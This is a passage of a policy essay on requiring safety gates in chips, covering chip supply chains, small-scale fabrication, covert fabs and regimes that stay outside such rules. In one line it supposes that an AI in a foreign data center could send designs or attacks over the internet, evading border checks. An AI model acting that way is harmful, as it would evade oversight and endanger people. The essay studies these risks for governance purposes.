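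Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. It depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all leading-edge processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. SemiMedia reported that the market-research firm TrendForce expects Taiwan to produce about 55% of the world's advanced chips in 2030, even after new plants open in the United States. If a few governments agreed, they could probably make these companies build gates into AI accelerators.

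### Where control chips come from

Mature-node chips made up 88% of the chips sold in 2023 but only 40% of their value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). Mature nodes account for about 60% of the world's chip-making capacity. ASML, Nikon and Canon sell lithography machines suitable for these nodes, and dealers refurbish used ones. More used machines may reach the market as plants move from 8-inch to 12-inch wafers.

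Taiwan had 49% of mature-node capacity in 2023, China 29% and the rest of the world 22%, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *China to boost its mature process capacity*. TrendForce expected China's share to rise to 33% by 2027 and Taiwan's to fall to 42%. Another TrendForce forecast, in I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*, put China at 39% by 2027. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) expected China to have a larger share of foundational logic, a narrower category that includes older processors and controllers.

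| What is counted | China's share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 28 to 65 nanometers, by market share | 18% in 2020, 31.5% in 2023 | None given |
| All mature nodes, TrendForce | 29% in 2023, 34% in 2024 | 33% or 39% in 2027 |
| All mature nodes, Congressional Research Service | None given | Over 38% by 2030 |
| Foundational logic, USTR | Nearly doubled in six years | About half by 2029 |

The 34% for 2024 refers to chips produced rather than capacity, but it suggests the lower forecast for 2027 was too cautious. China is also adding plants faster than any other country. Chinese companies account for nearly 70% of the expansion in mature-node capacity on 12-inch wafers, according to I-Connect007, while capacity on 8-inch wafers is likely to keep shrinking until mid-2027.

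### What a 28-nanometer chip can compute

Nvidia's Tesla M40, an accelerator from 2015, shows what an ordinary plant can make. Its 28-nanometer processor performs about 7 trillion 32-bit operations a second and draws 250 watts. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws 700 watts. Matching one H100 takes about 141 M40s and 50 times the power.

This comparison exaggerates how much the old process matters, because the two chips also have different designs. Unlike the M40, the H100 has special circuits for multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second, about ten times as many as the M40.

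Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), also from 2015, is a better guide to what a chip designer could do with a 28-nanometer process today. It was a dedicated AI chip that performed 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, or a quarter as many at 16 bits, within a power limit of 75 watts.

| Basis of comparison | Old chips per H100 | Power compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| M40 at 32 bits, H100 at 16 | 141 | 50 times |
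| M40 and H100, both at 32 bits | 10 | 3.4 times |
| First TPU and H100, both at 16 bits | 43 | 4.6 times |
| First TPU and H100, both at 8 bits | 22 | 2.3 times |
| M40 and H100, by memory speed | 12 | 4.2 times |

The TPU rows make the old process look somewhat better than it is. The chip handled only integers, whereas training normally uses floating-point numbers, and its memory was about a hundred times slower than an H100's. Still, the rows suggest that a modern design on an old process would need roughly five times as much power as an H100, rather than fifty.

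Frontier training would still be very awkward. Training Grok 4 would occupy 145,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 20 million M40s for the same time. The M40s would draw 5 gigawatts, or about 10 with the rest of the data center. They would also spend much of their time waiting for each other's updates. For a model with 35 billion parameters, the updates total 70 gigabytes per step at 16 bits per parameter. Sending them would take more than four seconds over an M40's connection, at about 16 gigabytes a second, but only about a sixth of a second over an H100's fastest links.

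With chips like the first TPU, the same run would take about 6.2 million processors and half a gigawatt of power for the chips alone. Around 177 processors of that size fit on a 12-inch wafer, so 6.2 million would use about 35,000 wafers if none were defective. A large plant can process that many in about a month. Making enough processors would therefore be easier than connecting them and giving them fast enough memory. A state might manage this if it accepted great waste, but a criminal group couldn't, and hardly anyone could do it secretly.

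Running a finished model is much easier. The compressed 17.5-gigabyte model that fits on a gaming card also fits on the 24-gigabyte version of the M40. The chip produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Even if it has to read every parameter for each token, its memory is fast enough to do this about 16 times a second. So one card with a chip made on a 28-nanometer process could write faster than most people read. Two 12-gigabyte cards would do about as well, because they need to pass only a few kilobytes between them per token.

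Driving an actuator takes almost no computing. Many hobby drones fly on a microcontroller that runs at 168 megahertz and is made on a 90-nanometer process. If it corrects the motors 1,000 times a second, it has 168,000 clock cycles for each correction. A DNA synthesizer, which mainly opens valves in the right order and waits, needs even less. These machines don't need any advance in chipmaking since about 2005, so a monopoly on EUV gives a regulator no leverage over them.

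### China's own machines

China can already supply some of the lithography machines needed to make control chips. SMEE, a state-owned toolmaker in Shanghai, had a 90-nanometer-class machine in mass production by May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). That is good enough for the drone's microcontroller. Machines for 28-nanometer chips have taken much longer. SMEE announced one in 2023, but no plant has used it.

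In July 2026 a source told Reuters that another state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was producing immersion DUV machines. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, puts output at about five machines this year and roughly 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML installs each year. The Chinese machines reportedly print 28-nanometer chips in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometers with multipatterning, but nobody has published their speed or accuracy. They contain many Japanese parts, and Tom's Hardware attributes this year's low output to delays at the suppliers.

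A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production of such machines in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the July news as an embarrassment for that forecast, but five machines for testing are not commercial production. If Aishengna delivers about 20 in 2027 and chipmakers use them for real orders, the forecast will look much too slow.

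Chinese plants have gone further with machines they bought from ASML. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses DUV multipatterning for its most advanced process, N+3, which produces Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights took the processor apart and concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that the process works for phones but isn't viable for data-center AI chips, because too few large chips would be free of defects.

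Size matters because a single defect can ruin a chip. If a wafer has D random defects per square centimeter, the share of chips of area A that escape is

e^(−A × D).

If a factory averaged, for example, 0.3 defects per square centimeter, 74% of phone chips of one square centimeter would have no defects, but only 9% of AI chips of eight square centimeters would. The usable share of real AI chips is higher because designers can switch off a damaged part and sell the rest. Designers can also join several smaller chips, though the result is somewhat slower and uses more power.

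China is a long way behind in EUV lithography. According to Tom's Hardware, a laboratory in Shenzhen has had a prototype that generates EUV light since early 2025, but it hasn't exposed a wafer. One Chinese team has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 from ASML's production sources. The government wants chips from the prototype by 2028, but people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, describes a newer light source from the startup Langdao Silex, which promises a commercial version in three to five years. The experts Jo interviewed doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. This conflicts less with the 2030 estimate than it seems to, because a laboratory could make a few chips without a machine fast enough for a factory.

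### Policy at the end of 2026

Western export controls mainly target advanced chips. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China and that the Netherlands began limiting some DUV exports in 2023. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further by barring sales of immersion DUV machines to five leading Chinese chipmakers and servicing of the machines they already have. Allies would get 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment.

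*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from December 5, describes an effort to pass the MATCH Act as part of the 2027 defense act before the year-end recess. It also cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. Germany, France and four other EU countries oppose the bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, is appealing directly to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). These governments broadly share American concerns about China but object to rules they didn't agree to. A gate mandate on ordinary chips would affect many more of their companies.

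The United States has dealt with mature-node chips through tariffs. In December 2025, after a year-long investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that China's drive to dominate the industry was unreasonable and harmed American commerce. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) set an additional tariff of 0%, which will rise on June 23, 2027, to a rate not yet announced. An earlier 50% tariff on Chinese chips remains. The two countries have agreed to extend their trade truce, according to Law360's *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*.

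The new tariff covers chips and wafers but not the finished products that contain them, so it would not apply to a Chinese microcontroller inside an imported pump. The Congressional Research Service lists a tariff on embedded chips among the options for Congress. Customs officers would need to know which chips are in a product to enforce either that tariff or a ban on ungated chips.

The Nexperia dispute shows how quickly a shortage of cheap chips can spread. Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, Wingtech, and makes transistors and other basic parts that often cost a few cents. In the fall of 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company. China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, and carmakers including Honda had to cut production. The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit told Yicai Global that about 70% of the company's shipments had come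 from that plant (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

The Dutch side then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese unit looked for other suppliers. By September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain, according to Yicai Global. The unit's managers have an interest in saying so, but Nexperia's Dutch headquarters makes a similar claim in its $2 billion lawsuit, which accuses the defendants of building a separate supply chain in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech denies liability. When an Amsterdam court imposed interim restrictions in November, Wingtech replied that they had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). So cutting off a supplier of mature-node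 parts caused trouble within weeks, but the Dongguan plant found replacements in about a year.

### Controlling what the factories need

Defenders of hardware enforcement can reply that even an old plant depends on suppliers. It needs machines, spare parts, pure chemicals and design software, and relatively few companies sell the best of each. Governments could require a license to buy these supplies and grant it only to plants that build gates into certain chips and let inspectors in. Since machines break and chemicals run out, a plant would have to keep complying long after it opened.

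This reply is strong for advanced AI chips, because a ban on servicing would affect the ASML machines that now make all of China's most advanced chips, and no domestic machine is ready to replace them. Chinese plants are preparing for such a ban by hiring independent engineers and buying gray-market parts. That may keep some machines running, but probably with more breakdowns and less precision.

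Older plants are harder to control by restricting their supplies because they have more substitutes. Chinese companies supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese plants bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, although their share of lithography equipment was only 18%. New capacity in China must now get at least half of its equipment from domestic suppliers. Design software is no better a chokepoint for these older processes, since free open-source tools can already produce complete designs for a 130-nanometer process.

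Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that limits on sales only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. ASML has an interest in that argument, and China adopted its plan to supply 80% of its own chip demand by 2030 before the strictest controls, in 2014. Still, controls give Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy Chinese machines they would otherwise reject. A gate mandate enforced through tool licenses would likewise give chipmakers a reason to buy from toolmakers anywhere outside the mandate.

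Governments also trade such controls away. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and lifted the restriction about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. China has its own chokepoints, and USTR's notice cites Chinese export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony. A safety rule that needs decades of steady enforcement would be exposed to trade disputes throughout that time.

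Even with full cooperation, inspectors would have a difficult job at the plant. The same model of microcontroller can run a toaster or a DNA synthesizer, and the plant usually doesn't know which, so a rule applied there would have to require a gate in every microcontroller. If that added ten cents to each of 30 billion chips a year, it would cost $3 billion, which the industry could afford. But the most basic parts, such as Nexperia's transistors, have no room for a proof checker, and someone can build a simple motor controller out of them.

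Checking that the plant obeys would be harder than paying for the gates. About 17,000 microcontrollers of four square millimeters fit on a 12-inch wafer. A plant that processes 40,000 wafers a month could produce 17,000 ungated chips by misreporting one wafer, and plants routinely scrap far more wafers than that. Inspectors would have a much better chance of noticing the 35,000 wafers needed for a secret training cluster.

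Inspectors could check designs instead of wafers, because a plant needs a separate set of masks for each product. But a large plant may make hundreds of products for outside customers, nearly all of them harmless, and inspectors would have to understand each design well enough to rule out a hidden way around the gate. They could reasonably do this for big processors, which are few and easy to recognize. For small control chips, it would make more sense to require the gate in the finished machine, though its maker could then leave the gate out and buy the same ordinary chips as everyone else.

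## Small and secret chip fabrication

A group that couldn't get ungated chips from an existing plant might try to make its own. Amateurs have made working chips in a garage and a garden shed, but the circuits are about as complex as commercial ones from the 1960s.

### From wafer to packaged chip

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon crystal. The maker grows an insulating oxide layer on it in a furnace, coats it with photoresist (a light-sensitive film) and projects a pattern onto the film. A developer solution washes away the exposed parts, and an acid or reactive gas etches the layer underneath wherever the film is gone. Doping adds traces of elements such as phosphorus or boron, which change how the silicon conducts. Deposition adds new layers, including the metal that connects the transistors. After repeating this cycle for each layer, the maker cuts the wafer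 into chips and packages them.

Patterning limits how small a chip's features can be. Yield, the share of chips that work, depends more on dust, impurities and how accurately each layer lines up with the one below. Volume depends mostly on how fast the patterning tool can cover a wafer.

### What small groups have made

Sam Zeloof, an American high school student, made a six-transistor amplifier called the Z1 in his family's garage in 2018. Hackaday's *More Details On That First Home Made Lithographically Produced IC* (2018) lists four masks and 66 steps, which took about twelve hours. The main logic chips in the Apollo guidance computer of the 1960s also had six transistors each. That computer used about 2,800 chips, so very simple chips can be used for serious computing if someone can make enough of them.

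Zeloof's second chip, the Z2 (2021), has 100 transistors with 10-micrometer features. Intel used the same generation of technology for its first processor, the 4004 (1971), but the 4004 had 2,300 transistors, as Knight notes in *This college student made his own processor in a home garage*. The Z2 is also only a test grid, so chips of the late 1960s are a fairer comparison.

Zeloof avoided some of the hardest steps by buying wafers that a factory had already processed. In *Second IC*, Zeloof describes paying $45 on eBay for 25 wafers that came with the oxide and a silicon layer on top. Depositing the silicon at home would normally require silane, a toxic and explosive gas. The only major chemical that was hard to get was photoresist, which suppliers don't ship to home addresses.

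Of the 15 Z2 chips that Zeloof made, at least one worked completely. If each transistor works with probability p, independently of the others, a chip with 100 transistors works with probability p¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 1/15 gives p of about 0.973. At the same quality, a chip with 2,300 transistors, like the 4004, would work about once in 10²⁷ attempts. This estimate is too pessimistic because defects tend to cluster. Still, for half of such chips to work, no more than about one transistor in 3,300 could fail. The garage process is therefore much further from producing a 4004 than the matching feature size suggests.

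Students at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to make such work easier to copy. Their laboratory, the Hacker Fab, cost about $70,000 and took up 600 square feet (Hacker Fab, *HackerFab the opensource semiconductor fab*, 2023). *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes its patterning machine, which uses a digital projector instead of masks and costs about $3,000. The machine can print features of 2 micrometers, and the students have used it to make hundreds of devices, including transistors 5 micrometers long. These are single transistors for testing, which manufacturers could already make in the early 1960s, although Intel's processors of the mid-1970s had features of about the same size.

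The machine exposes about 0.6 square millimeters in eight seconds, so covering a square centimeter takes about 22 minutes plus the time to move between exposures. Speed is not a serious problem at this scale, but accuracy is a bigger one because layers can be misaligned by up to 5 micrometers, as much as the length of a transistor. Groups at the University of Waterloo and the University of California, Irvine have built copies of the machine.

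In 2026 a video maker called Dr. Semiconductor made a memory chip in a shed with a homemade clean room. *Making RAM At Home In Your Own Semiconductor Fab* (Posch, 2026) reports that the chip holds 20 bits and that its capacitors leak, though not too badly for the purpose.

Japan's Minimal Fab is a commercial system and much more reliable. It processes half-inch wafers one at a time in sealed carriers, so it needs no clean room. Each tool is 29 centimeters wide and 1.44 meters high (Hara, Khumpuang et al., *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product*, 2016). In 2019 a circuit engineer from JAXA, the Japanese space agency, used an automated line to make a working chip with about 1,000 transistors. JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) says that operating the line takes no special skills. Two years later the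 seller, Yokogawa, made a similar chip, and its *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* reports that all of the chip's roughly 1,000 transistors worked.

SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million for a line that fits in the area of two tennis courts and makes about 500,000 chips a year. Customers can also rent the tools. AIST's *クリエイティブミニマルファブ（CMF）2026年度単価表* (2026), a price list from the Japanese institute that developed the system, lists prices of 4,500 to 24,000 yen per step, so 100 steps would cost at most 2.4 million yen (about $16,000) plus fees for guidance.

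| Project | Largest circuit | Cost | Commercial product of similar complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeloof's Z1, 2018 | 6 transistors | Mostly homemade equipment | Apollo computer's logic chip, 1960s |
| Zeloof's Z2, 2021 | 100 transistors | Mostly homemade equipment, $45 for wafers | Arithmetic chips, late 1960s |
| Hacker Fab | Single transistors | About $70,000 for the laboratory | Single transistors, early 1960s |
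| Shed memory, 2026 | 20 bits | Not published | IBM's 16-bit memory chip, 1966 |
| Minimal Fab, 2019 and 2021 | About 1,000 transistors | From $5.8 million | Slightly simpler than Intel's 256-bit memory chip, 1969 |

A typical drone microcontroller needs far more than a thousand transistors, since one megabyte of program memory alone takes more than eight million cells. But a thousand transistors could open valves in a fixed order, so a well-funded group could make a very simple control chip with a Minimal Fab. Few companies sell this production line, however, and a government could require them to report their customers.

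Newer companies may make such tools more common. Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded Atomic Semi in 2022. This year they renamed it Fab2 and moved it to Texas, where they plan to mass-produce small fabs and build everything in-house, from the pumps to the lithography tools. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports that Zeloof's garage work reached features of about 300 nanometers, similar to commercial processors of the mid-1990s. InchFab, another startup, offers fabs the size of a shipping container for $5 million to $15 million, according to TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'*. These fabs use 4-inch wafers and mostly serve customers who need small numbers of specialized devices, such as sensors. If companies sold thousands of these fabs, inspectors would have many more sites to watch, though each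 would still make few chips.

The United States also has a startup, Substrate, that hopes to print leading-edge chips with X-rays. An analyst in TechInsights' *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* objects that Substrate has developed only part of one of the thousands of steps in chipmaking, and that the next opportunity to bring a new tool into mass production is in 2030. Even if Substrate succeeded completely, a small group would gain only a better patterning tool and would still need all the other steps.

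### Why electron beams are slow

An electron beam can draw lines about 10 nanometers wide without a mask. Laboratories have had this technique since the 1970s, but its problem has always been that it is slow (de Boer 2023, *Multi e-beam direct write*).

The beam has to deliver a certain amount of electric charge to each part of the pattern. For a dose D per square centimeter, an exposed area A and a beam current I, the writing time is

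t = D × A / I.

*Dispersive Microwave Sensing for Quantum Computing with Floating Electrons* (2026) gives realistic laboratory settings: a dose of about 230 microcoulombs per square centimeter and a beam current of one nanoampere. At those settings, one square centimeter takes about 64 hours. If the pattern covered half of a 12-inch wafer, a single layer would take about 2.6 years. According to *Advanced scanning probe lithography* (2015), mass production requires more than 100 wafers an hour.

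A stronger current would speed up writing, but electrons repel one another, so it would also blur the beam. *Improving the Resolution and Throughput of Achromatic Talbot Lithography* (2018) cites a rule of thumb called Tennant's law, under which the area that electron-beam tools can write per hour is proportional to the fifth power of the feature size, so halving the feature size makes writing 32 times slower.

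These speeds are tolerable for a few small chips. If the pattern covers half of a four-square-millimeter microcontroller, the beam needs 77 minutes per layer, or 32 hours for 25 layers. One machine could write a few hundred such chips a year if nothing went wrong. Zeloof has converted an old electron microscope to write patterns, though at first the beam never fully switched off.

An AI processor would take much longer. Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometer AI chip from 2015, has an area of about 3.3 square centimeters. On the same assumptions, writing one layer with the beam would take 4.4 days, and writing 40 layers would take nearly six months. A group could write only the ten finest layers with the beam and print the rest with light, but the beam work would still take six weeks. Nearly all of the chip's transistors would also have to work.

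Machines with many beams are faster. In a 2024 article in Chip Scale Review, the toolmaker Multibeam claims that its system is 100 times as productive as a single-beam one. If that held at these settings, one TPU-sized chip would take under two days. But making the 6.2 million such chips needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 30,000 machines for a year. Supplying the beams with pattern data is also hard. *Lossless Layout Image Compression Algorithms for Electron-Beam Direct-Write Lithography* (2015) cites an estimate that writing one 12-inch wafer a minute at 22 nanometers would require 48.7 terabits of data per second.

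I don't think a small group could make a useful AI processor in secret with any of these tools. It would also have little reason to try while a gaming card costs a few thousand dollars.

### Easier ways to get a controller

Simple control usually doesn't require making a chip. The easiest substitute is a microcontroller taken from a toy, a printer or a washing machine. Many of these can be reprogrammed through a few wires. Some makers lock their chips to prevent this, but a builder who needs one controller can try another appliance. Putting a gate in every new microcontroller would shrink this supply only slowly.

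Programmable logic chips are nearly as convenient. The buyer decides how the circuits inside connect, and can turn even a cheap chip into a small processor. A regulator could require the manufacturer to include a proof checker, but the buyer might configure the rest of the chip to bypass it.

A patient builder can also make a processor from separate transistors. The engineer Eric Schlaepfer designed a working copy of the 6502, the processor in the Apple II computer, with more than 3,000 transistors on a board about 12 by 15 inches. It runs at about a twentieth of the original's speed, which is too slow to stabilize a drone in the usual way but fast enough to open valves. To prevent this kind of construction, a regulator would have to restrict single transistors, which are used in almost all electronics.

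Some machines need no digital electronics. Rotating cams and switches controlled washing machines for decades. Germany's V-1 flying bombs of 1944 held their course with gyroscopes and compressed air. They were very inaccurate, but they could still hit a target as large as a city.

A builder who wants a custom chip can order it from a commercial plant. This autumn, wafer.space offered early buyers 1,000 chips for $2,000 (*Budget silicon manufacturing*), made on a 180-nanometer process like those used for leading PC processors around 2000. The company combines many customers' designs on shared wafers. *You Can Make A Microprocessor That's All Your Own* (List, 2026) presents one video maker's own microprocessor as an example of how affordable custom chips have become. A mandate would require such services to check designs, but for now they are far cheaper than even the Hacker Fab.

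Partly finished chips could be harder to control. GeekRadar's *Japan’s mobileFab puts a chipmaking lesson on a truck* (2026) describes a container for schools with three Minimal Fab machines. A fixed laboratory can make the transistors in advance, leaving students to add only the wiring. The wiring determines what the circuit does, so an inspector at the laboratory couldn't tell whether a wafer would become a classroom exercise or an ungated controller.

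### What a hidden plant would reveal

A state that wanted thousands of AI processors would need a real factory. Large modern plants can draw 100 megawatts or more and use millions of gallons of ultrapure water a day. They need regular deliveries of unusual gases, a staff of hundreds or thousands, and engineers who can repair the tools. The tools are hard to move discreetly. ASML has needed about 40 shipping containers to deliver one EUV machine.

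Construction also attracts attention. *Drone flyover reveals rapid progress at Elon Musk's new ATCF chip fab* (Tyson, 2026) reports on work at a Texas site that observers can follow from the air. That plant is being built openly, but a secret one would need similar earthworks and heavy power connections unless its builders converted an existing factory.

Small plants leave much weaker signs. The startup Nanotronics sells a modular fab for power switches that needs about 2.7 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities*. That is about as much as 2,000 American homes use, and an observer could easily attribute it to an ordinary factory. A Minimal Fab would be even harder to notice.

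Public reports of disguised chip plants are mostly about who owns them. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association that Huawei was building a network of plants under other companies' names, which could let it get around US sanctions. The association said Huawei had acquired at least two plants and was building three more. The Financial Times later used satellite images to follow construction at sites in Shenzhen that it linked to Huawei. The buildings were in plain view, but it was hard to find out who controlled them.

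China kept its prototype EUV machine secret for longer. Reuters revealed it in December 2025, months after its completion, and reported that some of the engineers had worked under false names. A single laboratory can therefore stay out of the news for months or years, though foreign intelligence services may have known more. No public report describes a large chip plant that stayed entirely hidden, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a well-hidden plant would not be reported.

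Secret uranium enrichment is a useful comparison because governments have spent decades looking for it. Iranian exiles exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed another, under a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. Neither was operating yet. North Korea hid its enrichment work more successfully. In 2010 it showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. Analysts had been watching the site by satellite for years.

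A large chip plant should be easier to detect than a centrifuge hall, because a modern centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year may need well under a megawatt. But it is much harder to prove what a chip plant is for. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of highly enriched uranium, which few civilian programs have any reason to make. Ungated chips leave no such trace, and the gases and machines used to make them are also used to make legal chips. A state would probably do better to make ungated chips in a declared plant and misreport some of the wafers than to make them in a secret one.

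Building a leading-edge plant is also slow. Japan founded Rapidus in 2022 with heavy state support and technology from IBM. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) calls it the first new leading-edge chipmaker in decades. Rapidus has an EUV machine running, has made a 2-nanometer prototype, and aims to begin production in 2027. A country building a plant in secret couldn't openly buy from ASML or recruit abroad, so it would probably need much longer or settle for an older process.

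Older chips would make the data center easier to find, because a frontier training cluster of TPU-like chips would draw at least half a gigawatt. A government could try to hide this power use by putting the cluster beside an aluminum smelter, which may use as much electricity, but it would still have to remove the heat and keep thousands of workers quiet. Only a few states have the industry to attempt this, and those states could more easily build the cluster openly and refuse inspection.

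## States that stay outside the regime

A state that refuses inspection can keep ungated machines for its own use. It can also host work that the regime has stopped elsewhere.

### Leakage

Climate economists call this leakage. If a regime cuts an activity by C inside its borders and the same activity grows by G outside as a result, leakage is

L = G / C,

and the activity falls worldwide by C × (1 − L).

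A low rate of leakage, meaning the share of refused orders that are filled outside the regime, is weak evidence that the regime prevents attacks. Ordinary customers who are refused may give up or change their order, whereas those planning an attack have a strong reason to look abroad. Suppose laboratories in member states turn away 1,000 DNA orders a year because the customers can't supply a proof of safety, and 300 of those customers then buy from laboratories in other countries. Leakage is 30%, and the number of orders filled worldwide falls by 700. But if ten of the 1,000 customers were planning an attack and all ten are among the 300 who bought abroad, leakage is 100% for dangerous orders.

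In *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, a 2014 review of economic models, Branger and Quirion found leakage of 5 to 25% for climate policies, with a mean of 14%. Charges on imports from countries outside the policy lowered the mean to 6%. Leakage from a gate regime would probably be higher, because steel and cement plants are expensive to move, while a customer can email a DNA sequence or send a computing job to another country in seconds.

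### Refusing, neglecting, hosting and exempting

A state that openly refuses to join is the easiest to deal with, because members know who it is and can restrict what they sell to it. Some outsiders may comply anyway. Taiwan, for example, isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States.

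A state that joins but doesn't enforce the rules may do more damage than one that stays outside, because other members will accept its certificates and sell it restricted equipment as though its gates worked.

Some states could sell registration or hosting to foreigners. Even a very small country could matter a great deal, since it needs only cheap electricity, a network connection and a government that does little checking.

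Finally, a state may apply the rules to civilians but exempt its armed forces. International rules on pollution from ships exempt warships, and the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Powerful states would very likely demand a similar exemption from rules on gates. The exempt machines would include armed drones. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council in November that AI is bringing greater autonomy to military functions.

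### Ships under flags of convenience

A merchant ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can usually choose that country. In 1922 an American company moved two passenger liners to Panama's register so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened its register, which a private company in Virginia runs, to foreign owners in 1948. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now have more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage on their registers, although their citizens own very little of it.

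In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. European governments couldn't rewrite Liberian law, but most ships eventually need to enter European ports. In 1982, 14 countries agreed that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that visited and detain the unsafe ones. They later published each flag's record and inspected ships from registers with bad records more often. This gave registers a commercial reason to improve, and Liberia's register now has a good record.

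Port inspections have much less effect on ships that can avoid the ports that carry them out. Since late 2022, hundreds of tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have operated without Western ports or insurers, often under the flags of countries with small ship registries, such as Gabon.

Members of a gate regime could inspect drones, laboratory machines and synthetic DNA at the border in much the same way. But an AI in a foreign data center can send its designs or attacks over the internet without passing through any similar checkpoint.

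### The Khan network

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked until 1975 for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took designs home to Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, and from 1987 a network around him sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Many of the suppliers were in countries that had joined the nuclear nonproliferation regime. A Malaysian company made centrifuge parts, companies in Turkey supplied electrical equipment, a South African firm built piping, and a front company in Dubai handled shipping. The Malaysian company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had promised not to build nuclear weapons, but it had no comprehensive law against exporting such parts.

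In October 2003 Western governments had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where inspectors found parts for thousands of Libyan centrifuges. Libya gave up its program that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. The network had operated for about 16 years and ended partly because the CIA had informants inside it, including a Swiss engineer who supervised work at the Malaysian factory. In April 2004 the Security Council required every state to control exports of this kind.

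Libya never got a working enrichment plant, because assembling and running thousands of centrifuges is extremely difficult even with good parts. An ungated synthesizer or drone would be much easier to build from parts bought in several countries, and each part would raise even less suspicion than a centrifuge component.

### How the Montreal Protocol drew states in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and foam. Its negotiators expected some production to move to countries outside the treaty, so they restricted trade with those countries. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Restrictions on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, followed. A factory outside the treaty would therefore gain little by taking over production from members. South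 Korea, which depended heavily on exports, joined in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The trade rules weren't the only reason. A fund paid developing countries to convert their factories, and the chemical industry found substitutes at a tolerable price. The rules also worked because the early members included most of the large producers and buyers. A gate regime could copy this for AI accelerators if the countries that control their supply joined. It would be much harder for ordinary control chips, because China makes a large share of them.

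### Why scientists could detect illegal CFC-11

Universal membership didn't end cheating. Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that annual emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

Rigby and colleagues then traced much of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Their *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) found that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Meanwhile, undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation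 Agency, a campaign group, got 18 Chinese companies to admit using CFC-11 to make foam. China stepped up enforcement, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their earlier level.

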